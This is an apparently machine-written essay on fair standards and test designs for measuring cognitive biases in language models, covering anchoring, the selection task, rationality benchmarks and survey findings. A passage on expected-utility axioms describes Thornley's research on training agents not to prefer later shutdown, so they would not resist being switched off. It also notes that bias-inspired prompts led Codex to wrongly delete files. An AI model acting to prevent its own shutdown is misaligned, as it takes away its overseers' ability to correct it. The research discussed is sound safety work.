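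In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and choose which to turn over to test whether every ace has a two behind it. The logically correct choice is the ace and the seven. In a tally that Johnson-Laird and Wason published in 1970, 4% of people chose that pair, 46% chose the ace and the two, and 33% chose only the ace.

Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, model the choice of card as a way to decide between the hypothesis that an ace always has a two behind it and the hypothesis that aces and twos are unconnected. They measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy, −Σ P log₂ P, which is 1 bit when the two hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The best card to turn is the one that is expected to reduce entropy most.

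Suppose 10% of cards have an ace and 20% have a two, and the hypotheses start out equally likely. If the rule holds, the ace must have a two behind it, and if not, the chance of a two is 20%. Finding a two would raise the probability of the rule from 0.5 to 0.83, and finding anything else would refute it. On average, the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.39, a gain of 0.61. The same calculation for each card, and for a pack in which aces and twos are common, gives these results.

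| Card | Gain if 10% have an ace and 20% a two | Gain if 50% have an ace and 80% a two |
|---|---|---|
| Ace | 0.61 bits | 0.11 bits |
| King | 0.01 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Two | 0.15 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Seven | 0.05 bits | 0.31 bits |

The best pair is the one most people choose when aces and twos are rare, but the logical pair when they are common. Under the model, the popular answer is therefore justified only if people are right to treat the two properties as rare, which Oaksford and Chater assume.

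Other psychologists contested the model. According to *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Evans and Over called it normatively incorrect, and Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. Oaksford and Chater replied that an equivalent measure would satisfy Evans and Over's concern. A later review, *Optimal data selection*, concludes that some version of the model still gives the best account of the task.

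*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on versions of the task. Every answer named a pair of cards, so random guessing would be right one time in six. With no worked examples, Chinchilla did no better than chance on arbitrary rules, such as one linking plural words to positive emotions, or on rules made of nonsense words. It did much better on realistic rules, such as one requiring travellers leaving the country to have shown a passport. People also do better on realistic versions.

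In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, Thorstad argues that there is no more reason to call this biased in a model than in a person. Chinchilla often turned the card that corresponds to the two, and he thinks its choices broadly fit Oaksford and Chater's model better than they fit logic. But most human errors are turning the two, while Dasgupta and colleagues found that Chinchilla's errors were split fairly evenly between the two and the king. Turning the king is a logical mistake, and it is also nearly worthless in Oaksford and Chater's model when aces and twos are rare, so that model can justify at most part of what Chinchilla did. Where Chinchilla's accuracy was at chance, there may have been no consistent interpretation of the task to justify.

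Thorstad also argues that Chinchilla could understand the logical version because it moved towards the logical answer after five rounds of further training. Dasgupta and colleagues in fact put five solved examples in the prompt, with no further training, and accuracy on arbitrary and nonsense rules stayed low. These results are weaker evidence of understanding than Thorstad suggests.

Chinchilla's answers to rules that contradicted common practice show why the choice of standard should depend on the job. When a rule required travellers to show a driving licence instead of a passport, the model mostly answered as if the passport rule still applied. That habit might do little harm where nearly all rules are familiar and odd wording is usually a mistake. But a company that wants to know who has broken a new and unusual rule needs to check every card that could reveal a violation, so it should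 judge the system by logic. Oaksford and Chater's standard suits a researcher who can make only a few observations and wants to learn whether two things are related.

### What counts as unbiased about drugs

Lin and Ng trained BERT-base, a small language model, to read a sentence that mentions two drugs and choose one of five labels. Four labels are for kinds of interaction, and the fifth, Negative, means there is none. (Thorstad names the model as GPT-3, but GPT-3 only wrote the softer paraphrases.) In the data set, 85.2% of cases are Negative. Lin and Ng took 20 test sentences from each of the five classes and replaced the medical terms with "N/A". They reasoned that an unbiased model could only guess at random, so it should give each label 20% of the time. They called any deviation from 20% availability bias, because the model seemed to favour the label that was most common in its training.

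After the model was trained on the full set, its bias score for Negative was 52 points, so it must have chosen Negative for 72% of the sentences. Lin and Ng report distances without a plus or minus sign, but the other labels' shares can be worked out because all the shares must add up to 100%. The result looks quite different when measured against how common each label is in the data.

| Label | Share of data | Share of answers | Points from 20% | Points from share of data |
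|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 85.2% | 72.0% | +52.0 | −13.2 |
| Effect | 6.2% | 8.3% | −11.7 | +2.1 |
| Mechanism | 4.9% | 3.3% | −16.7 | −1.6 |
| Advice | 3.1% | 11.7% | −8.3 | +8.6 |
| Other interaction | 0.6% | 4.7% | −15.3 | +4.1 |

By this measure the model chose Negative too rarely. Lin and Ng also trained it on four smaller sets, and only the version trained on the second-smallest set chose Negative more often than its share of the data (97.7%). Thorstad likewise argues from Bayesian reasoning that when a sentence contains no useful information, a reader should fall back on what is generally true, which here is that most pairs in the training data do not interact.

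He also objects that the 20% figure depends on how many labels someone chose to create. If the four kinds of interaction shared one label, the "unbiased" rate for Negative would rise from 20% to 50%, and a model that chose Negative 72% of the time would score 22 instead of 52.

Negative's 85.2% share of the data is not clearly the right benchmark either, because the words left after removing the medical terms, such as "competes with", may indicate the class. Lin and Ng drew equally from the five classes, so a reader who could identify every class from the remaining words would correctly answer Negative 20% of the time. A reader who learned nothing from those words would give Negative a probability of 85.2% for every sentence. Because Lin and Ng counted only the top choice, that reader should answer Negative 100% of the time. The model's 72% is too high if the right benchmark is 20% and too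 low if it is 85.2% or 100%, and the experiment doesn't determine which applies.

The purpose of the system may matter more than any of these. Suppose a hospital uses it to warn doctors about interactions. When a sentence reveals nothing, the chance of an interaction is 14.8%, so a warning is worthwhile if missing an interaction is more than 0.852/0.148, or about 5.8, times as harmful as a false alarm. In that case, a model that answered Negative to all such sentences would have the highest possible accuracy on them but would not suit the hospital.

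### Should capable agents obey the expected-utility axioms?

A system that acts for someone makes many linked choices. Some researchers have argued that any capable agent will obey the axioms of expected utility theory. The main ones are completeness (for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent), transitivity (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C) and independence (adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options doesn't reverse a preference). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms and a continuity condition chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

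The argument for demanding the axioms is that an agent that violates them can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with A, it pays to swap A for C, C for B and B for A. It now has what it started with and is three pennies poorer, and a trader could repeat the process indefinitely. Presumably, a capable agent would avoid this and so would obey the axioms.

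The philosopher Adam Bales sets out this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* and concludes that it fails, although he thinks the way it fails is instructive about how to model advanced AI. Another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, makes a related complaint in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*. The theorems people usually cite prove that an agent that satisfies the axioms can be described as maximising expected utility, but they do not prove that an agent that breaks an axiom will end up with something worse than it could have had.

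The gap is widest for completeness. Suppose an agent prefers a concert ticket with a drinks voucher to the same ticket without one, but has no preference between a theatre ticket and either of these. It might swap the concert ticket and voucher for the theatre ticket, then swap the theatre ticket for the concert ticket alone, and so lose the voucher for nothing. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After the first swap it has turned down the concert ticket with the voucher, so it refuses the second swap and avoids being exploited, even though its preferences are still incomplete.

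The rule works only if the agent has a record of the offers it has turned down. A language model keeps nothing between separate calls, so the developer would have to store that record and supply it each time. Critics also reply that an agent that follows the rule for long enough may come to act as if it had filled the gaps in its preferences. How often this would happen depends on the choices the agent faces, as does the risk of exploitation. An agent that trades against clever rivals may lose a lot through cyclic preferences, while one that books meeting rooms may never deal with anyone who could profit from them.

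Designers may even want to leave some preferences incomplete. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown, while still preferring better results to worse ones when the shutdown time is the same. Such an agent could work well but would have no reason to use resources to prevent its own shutdown. It would need a gap in its preferences rather than indifference, because a small bonus for staying on would make an indifferent agent prefer later shutdown. The gap would persist despite the bonus, but an agent with complete preferences cannot have one. The first published tests of the idea used simple agents in small grid worlds, so it is still unknown whether developers could train such a gap into a powerful system and preserve it.

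People's own preferences have gaps too. If someone hasn't decided how much extra commuting a larger flat is worth, an assistant should show her both the larger flat and the closer one and ask which she prefers. She doesn't want it to make up an answer and sign a lease.

Designers therefore have good reason to test whether an agent wastes its user's money in the sequences of choices it is likely to face. They have much less reason to require that it satisfy every axiom, and requiring completeness could rule out something useful. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, a designer can rate an agent's results by a utility function without giving the agent preferences that satisfy the axioms.

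### Matching the standard to the use

An evaluator can choose between the standards by asking who suffers if the system is wrong and whether there is a ground truth, meaning a right answer that somebody can check independently. If there is a ground truth, she should measure accuracy directly, because coherence and likeness to people are poor substitutes for it. Otherwise, she may have only those substitutes to go on. An allowance for limited resources is fair if the person who suffers also chose how much time and computation to pay for, but it is hard to justify to a patient or an offender who had no say. In Jev's case, nobody can look up the right sentence and the offender bears the error, so the developer should require the same sentence for the same case and shouldn't excuse the dice effect on the grounds that human judges might do worse.

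| Use | Is there a ground truth? | Who bears the error? | Main standard | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Yes, once the event is settled | Whoever acts on the forecast | Ecological: squared error on settled questions | Coherence, while the outcomes are unknown |
| Advice | Sometimes, and often late | The person advised | Ecological, with costlier errors weighted more heavily | Parity with the adviser the person would otherwise consult |
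| Grading | Usually only other graders' marks | The person graded | Coherence: the same work gets the same mark | Parity with careful human graders |
| Simulating people | Yes, what people actually did | Researchers and those who rely on their findings | Human-parity: the same errors, of the same size | Whether the match holds in new experiments |
| Acting for a user | Partly, in whether the user's goals were met | The user, and sometimes third parties | Resource-relative: the best result within the deadline and budget | Losses from inconsistent choices; whether it asks when the user is undecided |

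## Designing a test that is fair to a non-human system

Most tests for cognitive bias compare answers to two versions of a question that differ only in something that should not matter. Psychologists who run such tests on people can usually assume that participants understand the instructions, have not seen the experiment before, and have ordinary feelings and interests. None of these assumptions is safe for a language model, so an evaluator has to check them or design a test that doesn't depend on them.

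### State the norm and write matched versions

The developer of Jev should write down which standard she is applying, and which result would violate it, before she collects any answers. Otherwise she could look at the results and then pick a standard the system failed. Jhang published such a plan before the main experiments. It set the smallest anchoring effect that would count as important at an index of 0.10.

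She then needs a neutral version of the input, which could report that someone rolled two dice without giving the total. This would be better than deleting the line about the dice, which would also shorten the input and remove the mention of a game of chance, and either change could affect the sentence. Comparing a high total with a low one is stricter, because those inputs differ only in a number, but it can't show whether the high total raised the sentence or the low one reduced it.

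A third version should contain a positive control, which is something that ought to change the answer. Without one, a system that ignored the whole case file would pass every test for irrelevant influences. One of Jhang's experiments tested whether models favour an option just because the prompt describes it as the current arrangement. As a positive control, it included advice from someone who had reviewed the person's circumstances, which was expected to shift answers by at least 5 percentage points. For Jev, the control could be a line about an earlier conviction.

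### Check what the added material implies

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a model as anchored if its answers after a high hint and a low hint differ significantly, in the same direction as the hints. Of 162 differences between answers, only 11 went the other way. But *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) describes the hints as facts and expert opinions, and a sensible reader would also move towards an expert's opinion. The count is good evidence that the hints had an effect, but it doesn't show that the models gave them too much weight.

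A study of programming raises the same problem in a harder form. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) tested two code-writing models, OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen, on 164 programming problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function, a description of what it should do and a few examples of correct results. Before each problem, they placed an "anchor function" with the same first line, the opening lines of a correct solution and then a wrong ending, such as a loop that printed the inputs. After the problem, they repeated the correct opening lines and let the model continue.

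Both models solved fewer problems when the anchor function was present. When the anchor included at least one correct line, Codex reproduced the start of its loop in 32% to 61% of solutions. Only 3% to 11% of all outputs were correct solutions containing the loop, so few of these borrowings were useful.

In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, Thorstad makes three objections to Jones and Steinhardt's claim of anchoring bias. First, Jones and Steinhardt sometimes write as if the models start from the anchor and adjust, but they have no evidence about the process. Second, the anchors were relevant, since they resembled the right answer and contained part of it, so showing bias would require proof that the models relied on them too much. Third, even if the anchors had been irrelevant, the models were trained on mostly helpful text, so it was reasonable for them to treat code in a prompt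 as helpful.

The first objection is right, but the study is easier to defend against the other two. The prompt repeated the anchor's correct lines after the problem, so the anchor added only the wrong ending. A reasoner who weighs extra information correctly should also do at least as well with it, on average, as without it. These models did worse with the anchor, so they gave it too much weight on these problems.

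Thorstad could reply that the same weight might be right on average in ordinary files, where earlier code usually helps. Jones and Steinhardt did not measure that. They could have distinguished the two explanations by adding a comment to the anchor function saying that it had passed or failed its tests. If a model still copied the ending of a function marked as failing, the usual helpfulness of earlier code would no longer justify the copying.

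"Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases" uses human biases to guess how code models might fail, and these guesses led to prompts on which Codex wrongly deleted files. The paper's main aim is to find such failures, which doesn't require deciding whether the model is rational. A programmer whose files contain abandoned drafts benefits from knowing about the failures, whether or not they are biases.

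Even material with no bearing on the problem can carry information. In another experiment, Jones and Steinhardt put an unrelated function with a one-line body before each problem. Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the line, and it copied the line into 81% of its answers on average. Three of the five lines were placeholders that programmers can use to mark unfinished code, and Codex copied each of these more than 90% of the time. It copied the other two, which returned "False" or printed a greeting, 66% and 62% of the time. For a system trained to continue files, one unfinished function may be reasonable evidence that the next will be unfinished too. That cannot explain all the copying, but it could explain why the placeholders had more effect.

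### Match the conditions of the human study

If the added material carries no information and the system still fails, the failure may have nothing to do with the ability under test. Rathkopf and Millière separate performance, which is how closely behaviour meets a standard of success, from competence, which is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because of panic. Researchers often warn that a model's good performance may hide a lack of competence, but they seldom consider that poor performance may hide competence. Rathkopf and Millière use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a failure always shows that the ability is missing. They distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor that can cause a competent system to fail.

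**Auxiliary task demands** are things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank studied whether language models are sensitive to grammar. In one method, they showed a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which sentence was better. In the other, they asked nothing and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. The second method often gave better results. Answering the question requires a model to judge sentences explicitly, and a system can track grammar without being able to do that.

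These demands distort a comparison when they are heavier for one side. Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models on nested sentences such as "The dogs that the boy who owns the cats likes are barking", where the verb has to agree with a distant noun. Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen. Psychologists who compare animals with humans face the same difficulty. An animal may fail to remove a mark that it sees in a mirror because the mark doesn't bother it, in which case the failure isn't evidence about whether it recognises itself.

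Matching the human test conditions can also mean giving the model less help. The people in the wheel-of-fortune experiment saw no solved examples and no warning about anchoring. An evaluator who adds either to a model's prompt may learn how to reduce its anchoring, but she can't compare the result with the human one.

Deciding whether a demand is auxiliary at all is harder. Webb and colleagues gave models analogies such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" (the answer is MNQ), and the models matched or beat the average person. The models did worse when Lewis and Mitchell changed the order of the alphabet, which led the pair to conclude that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, which the models could not do reliably without running a program. Rathkopf and Millière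 think this could explain the gap. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the printed alphabet.

A defender could explain away any failure by calling some part of the task auxiliary. Rathkopf and Millière require that an auxiliary demand lower performance and be conceptually independent of the ability being tested. An evaluator can check the first requirement by testing the demand separately, for example by showing a model the reordered alphabet and asking only which letter comes two places after M. If the model fails this question as often as it fails the analogies, the analogies are poor evidence about its reasoning. If it counts well and still fails the analogies, Lewis and Mitchell's conclusion becomes more plausible.

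**Test-time computational bottlenecks** are limits on how much computation a model can do before it answers, such as the limit on what it can work out without a chain of thought. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can refine its internal state repeatedly without writing anything. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because "the ____ were too big". After a few rounds of refinement the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks". A test that stopped the model early would have missed its ability to fill the gap correctly.

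**Mechanistic interference** occurs when a network has learned a sound method but another process disrupts it. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do addition in which totals wrap around, like hours on a clock. It developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept causing errors on new sums until further training removed the memorised answers. Evaluators can seldom detect this interference from answers alone. Rathkopf and Millière recommend looking inside the model, but they warn that researchers can find a plausible mechanism there that contributes little to the model's behaviour.

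How much these factors matter depends on the claim. An evaluator must account for them before concluding that a model cannot reason about probability. But a hospital that runs a model without a chain of thought should test it exactly that way, because its patients will get the answers the model gives in that setting. The hospital can count an error as a failure even if letting the model reason for longer would have prevented it.

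### Allow for methods that people do not use

A model can also pass a test and still be judged unfairly if critics dismiss its method because people don't use it, which is the mechanistic chauvinism that Rathkopf and Millière warn against. They would call a network competent at addition if it used a general procedure that no person uses, but not if it looked up memorised sums, because it would then fail on new ones. An evaluator should therefore test whether a method works on new cases instead of asking whether people use it.

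Rathkopf and Millière accept that research has to start from human abilities, but as a guide to what to look for, without treating human features as necessary conditions. This is their reply to the possible objection that human thinking is the only suitable yardstick, because it is the only clear example of thinking with language and because models learn from human text. If the definition of an ability included its physical implementation in a brain, no computer could have that ability, and experiments would be pointless. They expect researchers to revise their categories as they learn how models work, perhaps until the categories no longer resemble the human ones.

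An evaluator can start with a list of human biases, such as anchoring and framing, and add errors that people do not make, such as GPT-4's lower accuracy on less common ciphers. But if researchers keep revising the definition of "anchoring" to fit what they find in models, they can no longer compare their results with human data on anchoring. An evaluator who changes the definition should give the effect a new name or report the original measure alongside the new one.

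### Leave out questions that need a human life

Better matching can't make some human tests fair, because they measure something the model may not have. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a wide range of questionnaires, reasoning problems and games, told them to respond as participants, and compared their scores with published human results. Almost all the models, except smaller ones, did better than people on regret aversion. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v2.5 did poorly on illusion of control and bias blind spot, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that these models have trouble applying rationality in practice.

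Regret aversion is the tendency to avoid a good option because one would feel bad if it turned out badly, as when someone refuses to swap a lottery ticket for an equally good ticket plus some cash. A model that answers such a question in a single call has no money at stake and never receives the lottery result. If it has no regret to avoid, it can choose the better option without resisting regret, so its score shouldn't be described as "better than human." The question would still test for the mistaken belief that swapping changes the odds.

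The illusion of control is the belief that one can influence chance events, for example by choosing one's own lottery numbers. Part of it is a false belief about probability. An evaluator can test any system for this belief by asking whether a ticket with chosen numbers is more likely to win than one with random numbers. Another part may be a feeling of involvement in one's own choice. A model's rating of how much control it would feel is weak evidence of that feeling, because its training text contains many statements by people about feeling in control.

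A bias blind spot is the belief that one is less biased than others. Psychologists usually detect it in groups, because most people in a group can't be less biased than its typical member. A model that claims to be less biased than the average person may be right, and so may every copy of it. The claim is a mistake only if the model actually errs as often as people do, which a questionnaire does not measure. A model instructed to respond as a participant may also imagine an ordinary person and correctly predict that this person would deny being biased. The test would then score the model as irrational for an accurate prediction.

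Other scales in the benchmark vary in the same way.

| Scale | What it measures in a model | What an evaluator could measure instead |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | The gap between stated confidence and accuracy, as in people | Nothing else needed |
| Reasoning problems with right answers | Accuracy, unless the model has memorised the answers | The same problems with new content |
| Enjoyment of hard thinking | How the model describes itself | How much it computes on hard problems when free to choose |
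| Control of emotions | How the model describes itself | Possibly nothing, unless it has emotions to control |
| Willingness to take risks, for example in extreme sports | The model's picture of what a person would say | The quality of the risk advice it gives to a described person |

A question written for people is still valid for a model if its right answer doesn't depend on who is answering, or if the evaluator can check the model's description of itself against its behaviour. Including scales whose questions meet neither condition in an average rationality score makes the score less meaningful, even if those scales are well established in psychology.

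### Use questions the model has not already seen

Textbooks and websites have described the classic experiments so often that a model may recognise one and recall the accepted answer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this could have raised their scores. An evaluator can check for this recall by giving the model both the famous wording and a new version with the same structure. If the model makes the error only in the new version, its success on the old one probably came from memory. *Anchors in the Machine* uses alternative questions and anchors for this reason.

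Using only invented questions creates the opposite problem, since gpt-oss-120B ignored anchors on familiar questions but repeated them on invented ones. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* also reports that telling the model which effect the experiment tested did not reduce its use of the anchor. People usually have partial knowledge and rely partly on the anchor, so comparing the model with them requires questions on which it also has partial knowledge.

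In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of estimates from a separate group that saw no anchor. An evaluator can do the same for a model by asking it each question repeatedly without an anchor. If nearly all the answers are identical, the two percentiles coincide and the question is unsuitable. This will remove many questions for strong models. When Jhang screened for facts the models already knew, GPT-6.1 Sol and both participating versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash knew so many that the planned anchoring tests on those models became merely descriptive.

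Accuracy alone is a poor guide to which questions to keep in an anchoring test. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman (2026) that models can resist anchors when they are confident, even if they are wrong, and remain susceptible when they are unsure, even if they are right. Two equally accurate systems may therefore differ in anchoring only because one is more confident.

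### Vary the wording, repeat the test and measure the shift

A single prompt can produce an effect through an accident of phrasing or position. An evaluator should therefore write several versions of each question, reverse the order of any options and change where the anchor appears in the prompt. She should also run every version repeatedly, in separate calls, because a model's answers vary. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) used controlled variations of 220 handwritten scenarios, and Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) generated 30,000 tests for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*.

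Suppose a model estimates a quantity after seeing either 100 or 900, and its median estimates are 420 and 540. The anchoring index is then

(540 − 420) / (900 − 100) = 120/800 = 0.15.

The median estimates were 420 with the anchor of 100 and 540 with the anchor of 900, a gap 15% as large as the gap between the anchors. On the logarithmic scale that Jhang used, the same estimates give ln(540/420) / ln(900/100), or 0.11, so researchers have to state which scale they use. The index can also hide a difference in how strongly each anchor affects the estimate. If the median without an anchor is 500, the low anchor lowered the estimate by 80 of a possible 400 units (0.20), while the high anchor raised it by only 40 of 400 (0.10).

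An index of 0.15 could be noise, depending on how much the answers vary between runs. Suppose the answers under each anchor are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200. With 100 runs per anchor, the 95% interval for the index is about 0.06 to 0.24, so the shift is probably real. With 10 runs per anchor, the interval is about −0.12 to 0.42, which includes both 0 (no anchoring) and 0.4, the bottom of the 0.4 to 0.6 range that Huang and colleagues give for people.

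Running the same question more times reduces the uncertainty about that question, but it can't show that the model anchors on others. The evaluator needs more questions for that, and she should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions, as Jhang did, instead of treating every run as new evidence.

The index is safer than standard deviations for comparing models with people. Psychologists often report an effect in standard deviations, which reflect how much people differ in a human study but how much runs differ in a model study. The example's shift of 120 is 0.6 standard deviations when the standard deviation is 200. If the model's answers were more uniform, with a standard deviation of 20, the same shift would be 6 standard deviations, far larger than typical human effects, although the index would still be 0.15.

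Calculating the index can also introduce errors. Huang and colleagues ran each question 100 times per anchor for most models and used the absolute value of the index, so that questions on which a model moved away from the anchors would not cancel out those on which it moved toward them. But random variation then always adds to the average. With the figures above, a model with no anchoring at all would get an average index of about 0.11 from 10 runs per anchor and about 0.035 from 100. An evaluator can avoid this error by keeping the sign, or estimate it by calculating the index with two sets of neutral prompts.

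The last comparison uses a version that labels the anchor as random. Suppose the medians in that version are 488 and 512, which gives an index of 24/800, or 0.03. In that case, most of the original shift came from the model treating the number as a hint, which may have been reasonable. If the medians are instead 424 and 536, the index is 0.14 and the label has made almost no difference. The model may have overlooked the label or failed to act on it, but it no longer had a good reason to treat the number as informative.

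## What the tests have found, and what a human-like error shows

Published tests for human biases in language models vary in how well they meet the conditions for a fair test, and most covered models that developers have since replaced. Jev's developer can still use them to learn how often such systems make human-like errors, and whether such an error is good evidence of a human-like cause.

In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz treated GPT-3 as a participant in psychology experiments. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) reports that GPT-3 did as well as people or better, but that small changes in wording could sharply lower its performance, probably because its training data included the original tasks. The same year, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues gave a series of OpenAI models trick problems whose intuitive answers are wrong.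 In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The smaller models mostly gave answers that were neither right nor intuitive, larger ones mostly gave the intuitive wrong answer, and GPT-4 was overwhelmingly right. In this series the human-like error was a sign of progress, presumably because a model has to interpret the problem fairly well to produce the intuitive answer.

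Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2, twelve tasks on logic and probability, ten times each. GPT-3.5 made the typical human error in 22% of its responses and some other error in 44%. These rates were 17% and 61% for the smallest Llama 2, and 4% and 15% for GPT-4. The same model often gave different answers to the same task.

An answer that matches a human error can be misleading. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch. Most people think switching makes no difference, although it doubles the chance of winning. One response from the smallest Llama 2 model gave the same wrong answer, just after stating that the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching. An evaluator who looked only at the final answer would have recorded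 a human bias.

Some matches between model and human errors are also accidental. If a question has three options and one is right, a model that errs at random will choose the popular wrong answer in about half of its errors. A human-like error is informative only if the model makes it more often than random errors would produce it.

### What the larger surveys measured

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, for 30 biases. Each of their 30,000 tests puts the model in a manager's position and compares its answers to two versions of a decision. In one anchoring test, a marketing manager chooses what share of a budget to spend on a promotion. The second version first asks whether she intends to spend more than 87%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the answer shifted as a person's would. The average was 0.39 for anchoring and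 0.41 for framing, but only 0.11 for availability and about zero for the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take.

They also compared models by the average size of their scores, ignoring the sign, and found no clear link with a model's size or general ability. Random variation inflates any average that ignores the sign. The scores of a program that picked options at random had a signed average of 0.00 but an average size of 0.54, larger than that of any of the 20 models.

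*The Bias is in the Details* analysed 2.8 million responses from 45 models, the strongest being early-2025 systems such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Averaged over eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest Qwen2.5. (Wu and colleagues seem to quote this as the range for anchoring alone, which was 19% to 51%.) Larger models generally gave fewer biased answers, up to a point. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share fell from 57% at half a billion parameters to 31% at 32 billion, and was the same at 72 billion.

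Adding detail to the prompt reduced biased answers in the availability tests from 28% to 13%. But it increased them from 33% to 48% in tests of overattribution, the tendency to blame someone's behaviour on character instead of circumstances. The increase may have occurred because the extra detail drew attention to the behaviour.

The worst results in this survey were for representativeness, where the models gave the "biased" answer 49% to 60% of the time, depending on the level of detail. But the answer key is doubtful. In one example, one person wears overalls and boots, the other wears a shirt and dress trousers, and the question is which is the therapist and which is the electrician. The key counts picking the person in the shirt as the therapist as bias, on the grounds that either is equally likely, but clothes are evidence. If electricians are ten times as likely as therapists to wear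 overalls, and therapists wear shirts at least as often as electricians do, the odds are at least ten to one that the person in the shirt is the therapist. Some of the answers scored as biased are therefore sound inferences.

### Preferences and beliefs

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, separated two kinds of bias that most surveys mix. Ten of their questions concern beliefs, such as how much to conclude from a small sample. Six concern preferences, including a pair of choices from Kahneman and Tversky. In the first, people receive 1,000 and choose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more or nothing. In the second, they receive 2,000 and choose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. Counting the initial money, both choices are between a certain 1,500 and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Most people take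 the certain amount in the first and gamble in the second, which violates expected utility theory.

The study covered twelve models, the newest from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 generations, and collected 100 responses from each model to each question. More advanced models answered questions about beliefs more rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, while its predecessor did so for two. On questions about preferences, however, more advanced models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, and Claude 3 Opus did so for four.

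Bini and colleagues conjecture that preference training teaches models to choose as people do, while more data and computation help them find correct statistical answers. Recall from training text might explain much of the same pattern, since the questions kept the psychologists' original wording. Textbooks give the right answer to a question about sample size, but for a pair of gambles they mainly report what most people chose. A model that had learned the textbooks could therefore answer the first kind of question correctly and the second kind as most people do.

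A forecasting task in the same study was harder to answer from memory because it used freshly simulated data. The models saw a chart of a quantity that tends to return to its average. At each step, its distance from the average shrinks, on average, to a fraction ρ of what it was. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 10 above average, the best forecast is 2 above average for the next step and practically zero for the fifth. People forecast as if ρ were higher than it is. The large models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were close to the correct value one step ahead, which recall cannot easily explain, while smaller models made the human error. The large models also made this error when forecasting five steps ahead.

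### Biases that models share with people

Of the biases tested, anchoring has the broadest support. Malberg and colleagues measured positive anchoring in 19 of the 20 models they surveyed. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave 30 test items from the same benchmark, five for each of six biases, to seven model versions from the Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. All seven showed anchoring, which moved the average answer by 11% to 20% of the scale.

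Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is plausible. "All students read; some people who read write essays; therefore some students write essays" is invalid, because the readers who write essays might not be students. People often accept it anyway, but they are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form concluding that some students are professors. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, extended the earlier work on Chinchilla to GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2. They tested people and the models on the same newly written problems, which the models could not have memorised. The people and all the models were more accurate when the plausible answer was also the logical one.

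Even among problems of the same type, those that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models. This is better evidence of a common basis than similar average error rates alone, which could come from mistakes on entirely different problems. Plausibility affected people most when it led them to accept a bad argument. GPT-3.5 showed the same asymmetry, but Chinchilla did not.

Some biases are stronger in models than in people. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative American sample on moral dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias, the tendency to favour doing nothing over an action with a better balance of benefits and harms. A court that asked only whether a system has the same biases as people would miss this difference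 in strength.

### Biases that are missing or run backwards

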